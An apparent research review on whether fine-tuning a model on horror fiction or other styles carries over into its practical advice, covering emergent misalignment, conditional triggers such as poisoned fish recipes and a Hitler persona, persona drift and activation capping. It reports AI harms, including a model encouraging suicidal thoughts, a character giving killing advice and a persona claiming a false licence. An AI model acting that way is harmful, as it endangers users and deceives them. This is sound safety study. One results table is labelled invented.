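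Horror writers often imitate real documents, such as diaries, police files and inspection reports. Training on a fictional engineer's report that a certain type of gas leak never sets off an alarm could do more harm to a model later used as a home-safety adviser than training on a chapter about a ghost. Labelling the report as fiction might not stop the model from learning the claim as fact.

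## Whether carry-over reaches the advice or only its wording

Carry-over could affect the wording of the adviser's answer, its framing or the recommendation itself. Most experiments so far have counted harmful answers or repeated quirks, so it is still unclear how much training on a genre would change real advice.

The direct test would be to fine-tune a model on horror, other fiction or role-play and then score its medical, legal, financial or safety advice. A brief search of published research found no such test, but it did find several experiments in which researchers trained a model's style or tastes and then measured its judgement.

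### Refusals in role-play models

In the closest test of a role-play model, by Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 95 character models refused about 24 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original model. The change went beyond wording, since the character models gave help that the original would have withheld. But almost any fine-tuning might have caused some of the drop. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that training on correct advice also reduced refusals, by 19 points in a Llama model and by 31 in a Qwen model with its reasoning off. With reasoning on, the Qwen model's drop of 9 points was too small to distinguish from noise. None of these comparisons was planned, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

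The gap between characters is therefore stronger evidence about role-play than the average drop is, but neither measures the quality of advice on a harmless question like the tenant's.

### Swearing and a biased judge

A forum post, *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, describes an attempt to change only a model's style. The researcher collected plain answers about random Wikipedia topics, then had a model rewrite them with frequent swearing while keeping them factual and helpful. Two models screened the rewrites for hostility, speculation and other problems, leaving about 2,000 examples. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the rewrites and another on plain answers, then asked both the questions that Betley and colleagues had used to detect emergent misalignment.

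The first judge model scored a profane but harmless answer about the Svalbard seed vault 10 out of 100 for alignment. The researcher switched to another judge and instructed it that swearing was acceptable if the message was helpful. This reduced the bias against swearing but didn't remove it.

The researcher then read the 75 answers with the worst scores and found ten that were clearly malicious and two that were selfish without malice. The other 63 were neither, though many were rude, confused or politically radical. In one of the more disturbing answers, the model responded to the offer of a wish by asking the user to track down a woman who had left. The copy trained on plain answers gave no malicious answers.

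These counts depend largely on one person's reading of the answers, with family members checking ten of the ratings. The training had also made the model less coherent. Still, the results suggest that training on style mostly changes style, but can also change the model's character to partly match that style. The researcher thought all the answers fitted the sort of person who swears a lot. A judge scoring the horror-trained adviser could make a similar mistake and mark down the sensible answer about a "low growl" because it sounded sinister.

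### Unpopular tastes

In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 on examples in which a user asks an open question about something like music or architecture and the assistant names a preference that most people don't share. None of these answers is harmful, but after the training, an average of 15.9% of the model's answers to Betley and colleagues' questions were misaligned.

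The misalignment rate was notably lower when the assistant expressed popular tastes in the same settings and with the same force, so having opinions was not enough to explain the effect. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the assistant expressed them mildly and explained them at length. The result also held in Qwen2.5-32B. In Gupta and colleagues' test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was about 6%, and the model was often incoherent.

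Some of the test questions ask for everyday advice, so a trained taste can affect recommendations, at least in a model with no professional role. The reason is less clear. One reader of Woodruff's post suggested that the model might infer that the speaker is edgy and wants a reaction. If so, the same tastes should do less harm when expressed with embarrassment. Another reader asked whether the model had learned to say unpopular things in general, some of which happen to be harmful.

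Horror fiction may have less of this effect because horror is a popular genre. The risk would be greater if users asked for decorating ideas and the assistant said, unprompted, that it loves damp cellars.

### Slanted economics and unrelated opinions

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat measured changes in opinion in more detail in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), presented at an ICML workshop. They wrote 200 economics questions and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. The answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, and they mentioned no parties or politicians. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets of answers.

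They then asked about subjects that were absent from the training data, such as criminal justice, medicine and holiday planning. A judge model placed each answer on a scale from 0 (right-leaning) to 1 (left-leaning), and the shift was

Δ = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

On subjects other than economics, the average shift was −0.186 for the right-leaning model and +0.168 for the left-leaning one. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Scores on a school mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so a check of general ability would have missed the shift.

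The right-leaning model was also more likely to choose right over left when asked about physical directions. Across 160 questions, it picked options such as "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 54% of the time, compared with 47% for the original model and 42% for the left-leaning one. A political outlook would not explain this preference, so simple word associations may account for some of the training's effect, although they are a poor explanation for the changes on criminal justice.

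The effect was weaker in some conditions that resemble ordinary development. Rewriting the economics answers in the usual tone of a chat assistant reduced it, as did mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data. With the mixed data, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift and the right-leaning model kept less. In Gemma 3 12B, an open model closer in size to those that hobbyists train on fiction, the shifts were only −0.04 and +0.09. But 62 practical business and finance questions that weren't openly political still produced about three-quarters of the original effect in GPT-4.1.

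These models learned slanted opinions in one field and carried the slant into others. A horror-trained adviser would do the equivalent if it learned from stories that experts miss things and warnings come too late, then applied that outlook to advice about boilers. But the economics answers present opinions as the assistant's own, while a story attributes them to characters or leaves them implied.

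### Accurate advice in a wellness voice

Another of Graham and colleagues' datasets comes closer to separating framing from content. It contains accurate answers to 100 food-safety questions, rewritten in the voice of a polished wellness magazine that describes food as pure or compromised, clean or contaminated. The rewriting was meant to leave the advice itself unchanged.

They then tested how firmly the model pushed back when users described dangerous delusions. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.58 after the training. A model trained on pseudoscientific food advice scored 0.10. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model firmly corrected the idea. The model with the wellness voice sympathised and said it was "completely understandable that you'd want to take decisive action".

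This is the strongest evidence that trained framing can alter advice, because training on accurate answers led the model to leave out a correction that the user needed, but it comes from only one dataset and one model. The judge's separate score for how credulous the answers seemed rose by 0.48 on health questions and by 0.27 on control questions, so the judge may have been reacting partly to the wellness tone. That could also explain some of the fall in pushback, although the 5G example shows a real difference in content.

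An adviser model fine-tuned on horror fiction might show the same fault with a frightened tenant who writes that something is living behind the boiler and that they mean to get it out tonight. Even if the model knows that limescale can make a boiler noisy, it could treat the fear as reasonable instead of telling the tenant to leave the boiler alone.

### Answers the model takes to be false

Horror stories are full of false statements, and *Knowingly Wrong* reports that training on false answers can misalign a model even when the answers are harmless. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. An answer at the mildest level might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the most extreme level might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

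In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The other subjects showed the same pattern, and the less the model had treated an answer as true before training, the more misaligned it became. The trained models gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but still tended to choose the true ones in multiple-choice tests. The researchers attribute the misalignment to this conflict between a model's stated answers and what it still represents as true.

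How wrong an answer is doesn't settle the cause, because a more absurd answer is also stronger evidence that the speaker is joking or lying. A second experiment therefore kept the false claim fixed and changed how the training data presented it. The researchers chose 12 facts that the model already knew, such as the result of the 2016 Brexit referendum, and generated two sets of false answers for each. For one set, they told the model writing the answers to rely on the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described to it a coherent world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before training.

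For 11 of the 12 facts, the answers from a coherent world caused less misalignment. They also usually led the trained model to represent the false claim as true. A safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false dataset, so a developer screening the data for harm would have seen little reason to worry.

### Whether a story counts as a false answer

The researchers didn't test fiction, and there is good reason to treat it differently. In their training examples, the assistant gave false answers to factual questions from users who wanted the truth, whereas an assistant that writes a ghost story on request makes no claim about ghosts. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its test data, classing statements about fictional cities, drugs and words as neither true nor false. But that is how the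 paper classifies them, and a model might not learn the same distinction in training.

The distinction also depends on keeping the role-play request in the training data. If a developer leaves out the description of the narrator and pairs "What is that noise in my wall?" with the narrator's reply about the previous owner's ghost, the reply becomes a false answer to a practical question. This example would resemble the data in *Knowingly Wrong* much more closely than a novel does.

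The experiment on presentation suggests that, because a story builds a coherent world, its falsehoods could be less likely to misalign the model but more likely to be learned as facts. However, the coherent worlds in the experiment came with a statement that the claims were true, whereas most novels are plainly fiction.

### Labels that do not stop a model learning

A label protects less than one might expect. In *Believe It or Not*, researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The implanted claims affected practical work as well as direct answers. The tests for the baking claim included writing code for a smart oven, where a model that believed the claim would set the wrong temperature.

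The researchers then put warnings at the top of every document. One said that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another called it a fake from "Makebelievistan", and a longer one identified the false parts. The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims, such as a new law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, even though the models could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked. This agrees with *Epistemic Goggles*, in which models rarely remembered that what they had learned was fictional.

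An instruction to pretend worked much better. The researchers trained the model on chats with a system prompt that called the facts false and told the model to act as if they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer treated the claims as true. They suggest that the training changed a role-playing persona but not the usual truthful one. The same kind of instruction was less effective at the top of a document than in a chat.

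A horror role-play dataset with a clear narrator prompt may teach fewer false facts than novels do, even if the novels are labeled. This would fit Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that historical characters' false beliefs barely moved on a truth probe. Repetition also matters. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents about the same claim, and horror novels seldom agree on a fact about gas alarms. They far more often share a framing, such as treating the noise in the house as meaningful.

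Fiction can also affect answers through the prompt. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), researchers gave models a reliable source and an unreliable one, sometimes fan fiction, and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. No model managed this completely. An AI adviser that searches the web could therefore repeat material from a ghost story even if it was never fine-tuned on fiction.

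### Characters who claim to be doctors

Fictional characters on role-play platforms have given professional advice. In May 2026, the Pennsylvania Department of State accused the company behind Character.AI, a service on which users create and talk to characters, of practising medicine unlawfully (*Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity*, 2026). The governor's administration called it the first enforcement action of its kind by a governor (Fortune, 2026).

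The complaint describes a conversation between a state investigator and a character named "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator reported feeling sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, and then said it was within her remit as a doctor to assess whether medication could help. She also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a licence number that the state says is invalid. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April.

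These are allegations, and they concern false credentials more than bad treatment. LegalReader reported that the company replied that every chat carried a disclaimer telling users to treat everything a character says as fiction. By the company's account, Emilie was a fictional character. But a depressed person may still act on what the character says despite the disclaimer.

The case shows that a character can go from sounding like a doctor to offering a doctor's services, but not whether role-play training was responsible. Emilie's description assigned the model the role of psychiatrist, and Diep found that such prompts lead ordinary models to invent careers too. Character.AI also differed from a general assistant in its disclaimers and what its users expected, and the investigator did not ask a model without role-play training the same questions. General assistants face similar accusations.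 CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment.

### What the tenant might read

None of these experiments involved boilers or horror, so the table gives inferences about what similar effects would look like in the adviser's answer.

| Evidence | Level it makes plausible | Possible effect on the boiler advice |
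|---|---|---|
| Swearing | Wording, occasionally attitude | The rumble becomes a growl, but the tenant still hears about limescale and the engineer |
| Unpopular tastes | Recommendation, in a minority of answers | The adviser now and then suggests something reckless |
| Slanted economics | Framing and judgement | The adviser doubts that an engineer will find the fault |
| Wellness voice | Framing, and corrections left out | The adviser sympathises with a tenant who plans to open the boiler |
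| False answers | Recommendation, if the training data asserted falsehoods to users | The adviser gives dangerous instructions unrelated to any story |
| Labelled false documents | Recommendation, through a repeated false fact | The adviser says a certain gas leak never sets off an alarm |
| The "Emilie" character | Invented authority | The adviser claims to be a registered gas engineer |

Changes in framing may be the hardest of these to remove with a prompt. When Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 a system prompt describing an economist, its tone changed strongly, but its underlying views shifted less coherently than after fine-tuning. They add on their conference poster that the fine-tuned models seemed to take on specific personas reflecting details of the data.

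## Whether the assigned role lasts through a long conversation

A tenant with a noisy boiler may send thirty messages, and the model has to stay in the adviser role throughout. Most of the experiments so far scored a single answer or a short exchange. In longer conversations, models tend to lose an assigned role and answer more as they would without one. A horror-trained adviser that did this would return to whatever default persona the fine-tuning had left.

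### Measuring whether a model stays in character

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers with the character in its prompt, with what that role should be able to do, and with the answers the same model gives when it has no role.

A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it showed knowledge of the character's background, matched the character's style, and stayed in character. A reply that mentioned being a language model would lose marks for breaking character. The researchers also interviewed the models about the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and compared the results with the character's known traits.

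To test role-specific instructions, the researchers asked questions that the assigned character should answer well. The judge then chose between the model's answer and a reference answer, and the win rate is the share of these comparisons that the model won. To assess how closely the model in its role resembled the model with no role, they measured the gap between the two sets of personality scores. They also used a program to find word combinations typical of one group of answers but not the other.

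The comparison with no assigned role helps explain a fall in fidelity, because a model that stops sounding like its character may have become confused or may have gone back to its default. Tone and role can also change independently. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025), a proposal without experiments, lists them as separate things to check over time.

Holding a new hundred-round conversation before every test question would cost too much. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues therefore generated each conversation once, cut it at ten points, and placed each piece before the test questions. The score after t rounds is

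M(t) = average over questions x of s(f(p, h<sub>t</sub>, x))

where p is the persona prompt, h<sub>t</sub> is the conversation so far, f gives the model's answer and s is the scoring rule. Leaving p empty gives the baseline.

### A hundred rounds in character

The study covered seven models from four families, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models with 4 to 49 billion weights. Each played eight fictional characters, including Gaston, HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt. The conversations ran to 102 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chatbot logs. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character about its childhood, values and favourite books, or made ordinary requests, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon.

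All three fidelity ratings fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user made ordinary requests. The personality scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the model with no role. The win rate on role-specific questions also dropped, by about the same amount in both kinds of conversation. By the last round, the program found 41.27% fewer word patterns that distinguished answers in character from answers with no role. Even the longest conversations fitted well within the models' limits, so the models had not run out of room for the prompt.

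The fading of the role had some benefits. Models playing characters were at first more willing than the baseline to answer harmful questions, but this difference shrank over time. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, described pressure points when asked at the start of the conversation how to kill someone painfully, but refused when asked after 102 rounds. This is expected if the default persona is safe.

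Larger models lost less of the character, but the loss was still significant in the largest. The judge's ratings agreed fairly well with one researcher's overall (Cohen's kappa of 0.65) but hardly at all on the quality of general answers (0.12), so the results on character are more reliable than those on general helpfulness.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested no professional roles. A home-safety adviser is much closer to an ordinary assistant than a vampire is, so it has fewer distinctive traits to lose. A question about a boiler also calls for an adviser's answer, while a request for shortbread has nothing to do with being a vampire. The adviser role may therefore last longer than these results suggest, at least in a model without fiction training.

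### How quickly a role fades

Newer models can lose a trait in far fewer rounds. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. The average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 messages, 14 of them from the student.

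Repeating the whole persona description during the conversation slowed the later part of this decline by 35% to 38%. Instructions about the specific behaviour that had slipped slowed it by 87%, but nothing stopped it. If a company's adviser began to frighten tenants, instructions about that behaviour might work better than repeating the whole role description.

A role can also disappear at once if software stops sending the system prompt. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5. The agent had begun to refer to Paul as someone else. The software had sent Paul's description only at the start of each session. In experiments that repeated this error and then ran automated status checks, 37 of 40 sessions showed some failure. When the description was present on every turn, none of 46 tests showed a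 failure.

The loss of the role was easy to miss because some agents went back to chatting normally after the user contradicted them. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 of these agents who was speaking, only one answered as Paul. The others identified themselves as Claude, even though the earlier conversation with Paul was still in the model's context. A horror-trained adviser with the same fault would keep answering the tenant, guided only by its default persona and the conversation so far.

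Sometimes, however, the content of a conversation matters rather than its length. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) interrupted copies of real coding sessions, some with thousands of steps, to ask questions such as which programming language the model preferred. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of equal length. In the main session, 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.30 points on a 3-point scale, away from the cautious assistant manner and towards stating personal preferences.

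Ding and colleagues measured changes in models' default manner, not the loss of an assigned role. Across 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first measurement and declined slightly afterwards. Its size depended heavily on the judge, and some judges disagreed about its direction. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points while GPT-6 hardly shifted. These results give reason not to assume that every kind of drift builds up steadily.

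### The Assistant Axis

If a fading role gives way to the default persona, it helps to locate that persona inside the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) located it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions under five prompts per role. A judge model removed out-of-character answers. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over the remaining answers.

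They next looked for the direction along which these averages varied most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the model with no special role sat very near the consultant end. To get a direction that they could compute in any model, they defined the Assistant Axis as

v = a<sub>default</sub> − average of a<sub>role</sub>

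where a<sub>default</sub> is the average activity when the model answers as itself and a<sub>role</sub> is the average for one role. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to claim a human life, and pushing harder often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

In Qwen, "dramatic" and "enigmatic" were among the traits furthest from the assistant on this axis, and "grounded" was among the closest. A gothic horror narrator and a home-safety adviser would probably lie near opposite ends, although the researchers tested neither.

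Lu, Gallagher and colleagues then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested model had no system prompt. It stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away when users discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed it about the nature of AI. In one conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts.

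The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Practical questions and well-defined tasks kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular voice moved it away. A frightened message from a tenant could therefore get a worse answer than a question about the pressure gauge, even without a trained cue.

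Distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers to a follow-up question (0.39 to 0.52). Playing an angel or a demon moved the model about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

To limit the movement, the researchers used activation capping, which changes the model's activity h while it writes:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

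The term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activity lies towards the assistant end. The formula raises any value below a threshold τ to τ and leaves other values unchanged. Capping a band of middle-to-late layers in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a harmful persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the conversation about suicide with capping, Llama recognised the user's distress and suggested contacting other people.

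The tests used simulated users and open models without reasoning. Capping also helps only if the default persona is worth preserving. If horror training has changed that persona, an axis and threshold taken from the fine-tuned model could hold the adviser at the altered default. A developer would probably do better to take both from the original model, provided the axis still represents the same thing after fine-tuning.

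### Damage to the ability to play characters

Fine-tuning might also make a model worse at holding any role. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that harmful fine-tuning damages the internal mechanisms that represent different characters and keep them distinct. This could happen with or without a shift in the model's default persona.

The study tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models, each in its original form, after training on insecure code and after training on secure code. Every version answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values as 100 different people, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. It answered each question ten times per person on a scale from 0 to 5, producing about 30,000 ratings per version.

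Insecure code made the answers more extreme. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its original answers, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Answers also became less repeatable. Costa and Vicente measure this as

R = 1 / σ̄

where σ̄ is the average standard deviation when the same character answers the same question repeatedly. Across the four models, R fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. Most of this instability therefore came with fine-tuning in general, though the kind of instability differed. After secure code, answers that varied mostly moved by one point, while after insecure code they often moved by two or more.

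A personality questionnaire gave similar results in GPT-4o. The model could still follow instructions, because it answered all 300 questions correctly in a test that used the same number format without a role. Its general knowledge showed no detectable loss.

The evidence that characters became less distinct is weaker. After insecure code, the average answers of different characters actually moved further apart, by 70% on one measure. Costa and Vicente interpret this as a loss of nuance, because characters agreed or disagreed completely where they had once given intermediate answers. They found more direct evidence in Qwen3-235B by measuring how many independent directions represented 1,000 characters in the model's activity. In the last layer, this number fell 10.5% from its level in the original model, about 7 percentage points more than after secure code. Averaged over all layers, the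 difference between the two kinds of training was only about half a point.

For a fiction model, the secure-code result may matter more than the insecure-code result, because it suggests that even harmless fine-tuning can make a role less steady from one answer to the next. Training on many well-played characters might have the opposite effect, since it gives the model practice at staying in role, but Costa and Vicente did not test that.

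Even if the assigned role did not fade, a tenant would be more likely to see horror in a long conversation than in a short one, because each answer would carry some chance of a slip. If the adviser had a 3% chance of slipping into horror in each answer, independently of the others, the chance of at least one slip in 30 answers would be about 60%.

### Why carry-over might grow

The results suggest a further risk, although no one has tested it on a fiction-trained model. If an adviser role fades towards the default, and horror training has changed the default, then carry-over should become more common as the conversation continues. A simple model of this is

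c(t) = w(t) c<sub>adviser</sub> + (1 − w(t)) c<sub>default</sub>

where c(t) is the rate of carry-over after t rounds and w(t) is the remaining influence of the adviser role. Suppose that horror appears in 2% of answers when the role is fully in force and in 20% when there is no role. As w falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the rate rises from 3.8% to 11%.

The calculation assumes that fine-tuning changed the model's default behavior. If the model writes horror mostly when given a narrator prompt, the rate with no assigned role might also be 2%. In that case, as the adviser role weakened, the model would become an ordinary assistant. Its replies to the tenant would be somewhat less professional in manner, but it would not start writing horror.

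Carry-over could also reinforce itself, because the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) gave models series of related questions and recorded whether behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy recurred. In one sycophancy test, three open models gave a sycophantic answer 55% of the time after another sycophantic answer, and 23% of the time otherwise. The latest answer had the most influence, and the effect was weaker when the questions changed topic. A conversation about one boiler stays on topic, so a first answer full of dread might make a second more likely, and a plain first answer should likewise make later answers more likely to be plain.

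### Why a tenant's questions might restore the role

The tenant's messages could instead keep the adviser professional. In one of Lu, Gallagher and colleagues' conversations, a user told Qwen to play a broker who arranges insider trading. The model gave unethical help at first, but ordinary requests for explanations moved it back towards the assistant end of the axis. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half the attempts.

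Models can also pick up the style of whoever they are talking to. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate each other for 20 turns. Models talking to copies of themselves each settled into a recognisable style, but in mixed pairs they moved towards their partners' styles. Some were much more easily influenced than others. If people have a similar effect, a calm tenant would help to keep the adviser calm, and a frightened one might bring out the horror style.

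The broker example is hard to apply to a fiction-trained model. Qwen's default persona was similar to a sensible professional, so a return to one looked like a return to the other. Horror training may have made the two less alike. Practical questions might then bring back either the altered default or the plain manner that the original assistant used for such questions.

To tell the possibilities apart, a developer could give the original and fine-tuned models the same adviser prompt and the same series of routine tenant messages. At several points, the developer would copy the conversation and ask a fixed test question in the copy, so that the test did not affect the rest of the original conversation. The developer should also ask the fine-tuned model the same questions without assigning it a role, to show how it would behave if the role's influence faded.

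| Measurement in the fine-tuned adviser | If the role fades towards a changed default | If routine questions restore a professional manner |
|---|---|---|
| Carry-over on the fixed test question | Rises with length | Stays level or falls |
| Likeness to the fine-tuned model with no role | Rises | Stays level or falls |
| Likeness to the original model as an adviser | Falls | Rises |
| Effect of repeating the adviser prompt late on | Carry-over drops | Little change |

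The developer could test how much carry-over depends on the user's tone by running a second series of messages, matched for length, from a frightened tenant. In a third series, the developer could replace the adviser's earlier answers with the original model's. If carry-over then fell, the adviser's earlier answers had been helping to sustain it.

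## How to test for carry-over and reduce it

A developer can measure how much horror training has changed an adviser by comparing three versions of one model: the original, a copy fine-tuned on horror stories, and a copy fine-tuned on neutral stories. The two sets of stories should match in number, length, format, system prompt, and whether people or a model wrote them. Each version then answers the same questions from tenants, once with the adviser prompt and once with no system prompt.

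### A test with a neutral control

Comparing the model trained on horror with a copy trained on neutral stories separates the effect of horror from the changes that almost any unusual fine-tuning causes. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) similarly compared unpopular tastes with popular ones.

The developer should write the questions in pairs that call for the same advice, with one worded as an ordinary question and the other like the opening of a story. For example, "The boiler rumbles when the heating comes on" could be paired with "Every night, just after the heating comes on, something in the boiler begins to rumble." The developer should also write several adviser prompts with different layouts, since Zhang concludes from the role-play experiments with hidden information that results from one prompt format do little to predict results from another.

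Judges then give each answer three separate scores:

- **Wording:** does the answer use horror vocabulary or imagery?
- **Framing:** does it hint at hidden causes, doubt that help will work, or raise the stakes without a reason?
- **Recommendation:** would a gas engineer accept the steps and warnings?

The judges should not know which model wrote an answer or what prompt the model was given. Purple prose could still reveal that an answer came from the horror model, so another model should reduce each answer to a plain list of steps and warnings before anyone scores the recommendation. A gas engineer should check a sample of the scores, and someone should check that the lists leave out nothing from the original answers.

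The table gives invented results for framing, as the share of answers that frighten the tenant needlessly.

| Model | Adviser prompt, ordinary questions | Adviser prompt, story-like questions | No system prompt, ordinary questions | No system prompt, story-like questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 6% | 2% | 8% |
| Trained on neutral stories | 4% | 11% | 5% | 15% |
| Trained on horror stories | 7% | 29% | 13% | 41% |

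The genre effect for system prompt s and question type q is

G(s, q) = r<sub>horror</sub>(s, q) − r<sub>neutral</sub>(s, q)

where r is the rate in the table. With the adviser prompt, G is 3 points on ordinary questions and 18 on story-like ones. A comparison with the original would have given 5 and 23, and so blamed horror for changes that any stories would have caused. With no system prompt, G is 8 and 26. In this example the adviser prompt removes more than half of the genre effect on ordinary questions and less than a third of it on story-like ones.

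Measuring a small effect takes many answers. With 400 answers behind each rate, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.2 points either way, so the true difference could be zero. With 2,000 answers behind each rate, the margin shrinks to about 1.4 points. These margins hold only if the answers are independent, but repeated answers to one question tend to be alike, so adding questions helps more than collecting more answers to the same ones. The developer should also train each copy several times, because identical training on the same data can produce models that behave quite differently.

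### Why a clean result can mislead

The story-like questions matter because a model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions and matched the original model on a truthfulness test. But when they changed one of those questions so that the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

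The fish experiment tested whether mixing in good data removes the problem. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, which have little in common. When insecure code made up 20% of the training data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned. That rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the code it was trained on.

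Training on good data afterwards worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful chats, a model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the Python prompt, while the original model gave none.

They also tested inoculation prompting, in which the training examples carry a system prompt that accounts for the bad behaviour. One dataset mixed 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography with about 3,000 harmless examples. The system prompt in training was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. The prompts "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could also trigger the persona. With the "be funny" prompt, models from some training runs never claimed to be Hitler, while models from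 others did so 90% of the time. A fiction developer who uses role-play instructions in training should expect related prompts to have similarly unpredictable effects.

In the security-course control, users had asked for the insecure code. GPT-4.1 trained on that data almost never gave misaligned answers to standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when a note about preparing class materials surrounded the question. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect. The GPT-4.1 result makes the control less reassuring and supports the cue explanation, in which the model ties the bad behaviour to the request.

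Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies that depend on context. The remedies they tested act mostly on the general tendencies. They add that someone who has not seen the training data is unlikely to guess the cues that trigger the context-dependent ones. The developer of a horror model has seen the data and can include those cues in the test.

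*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) sorts test prompts of this kind into categories. The examples below adapt those categories to a model trained under the prompt "You are the narrator of a gothic horror story."

| Category | Example of a test prompt |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | You help people plan train journeys. |
| Same structure | You are the secretary of a village cricket club. |
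| Negated | You are not the narrator of a gothic horror story. |
| Shared keyword | You are a guide to gothic cathedrals. |
| Same field | You help customers in a bookshop choose horror novels. |

After each prompt, the tester asks about the boiler. Some prompts will make any model a little more dramatic, so Riché and colleagues define the strength of a trigger P as

S(P) = [r<sub>trained</sub>(P) − r<sub>trained</sub>(N)] − [r<sub>original</sub>(P) − r<sub>original</sub>(N)]

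where N is a neutral prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant." Suppose that the cathedral prompt raises frightening answers from 3% to 12% in the horror model and from 2% to 5% in the original. The strength is then 9 − 3 = 6 points. If the copy trained on neutral stories showed the same rise, horror would not be the explanation.

### Preserving the default persona during training

Zhao and colleagues derived a remedy from their theory that habits spread between roles through the default persona. Persona-preserving regularization adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

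L(θ) = −E[log p<sub>θ</sub>(y | s<sub>train</sub>, x)] + E[KL(p<sub>0</sub>(· | s<sub>ref</sub>, x) ‖ p<sub>θ</sub>(· | s<sub>ref</sub>, x))]

E means an average over examples. The first term is the usual error on the training answers y under the training prompt. The second compares the model with p<sub>0</sub>, a frozen copy of the original, under a reference prompt s<sub>ref</sub>. KL, which SaRFT also uses, measures the distance between probabilities. Zhao and colleagues used the model's default, with no added system prompt, as the reference. The model can then learn the new behaviour under the training prompt, while the second term penalises any change in how it answers with no added system prompt.

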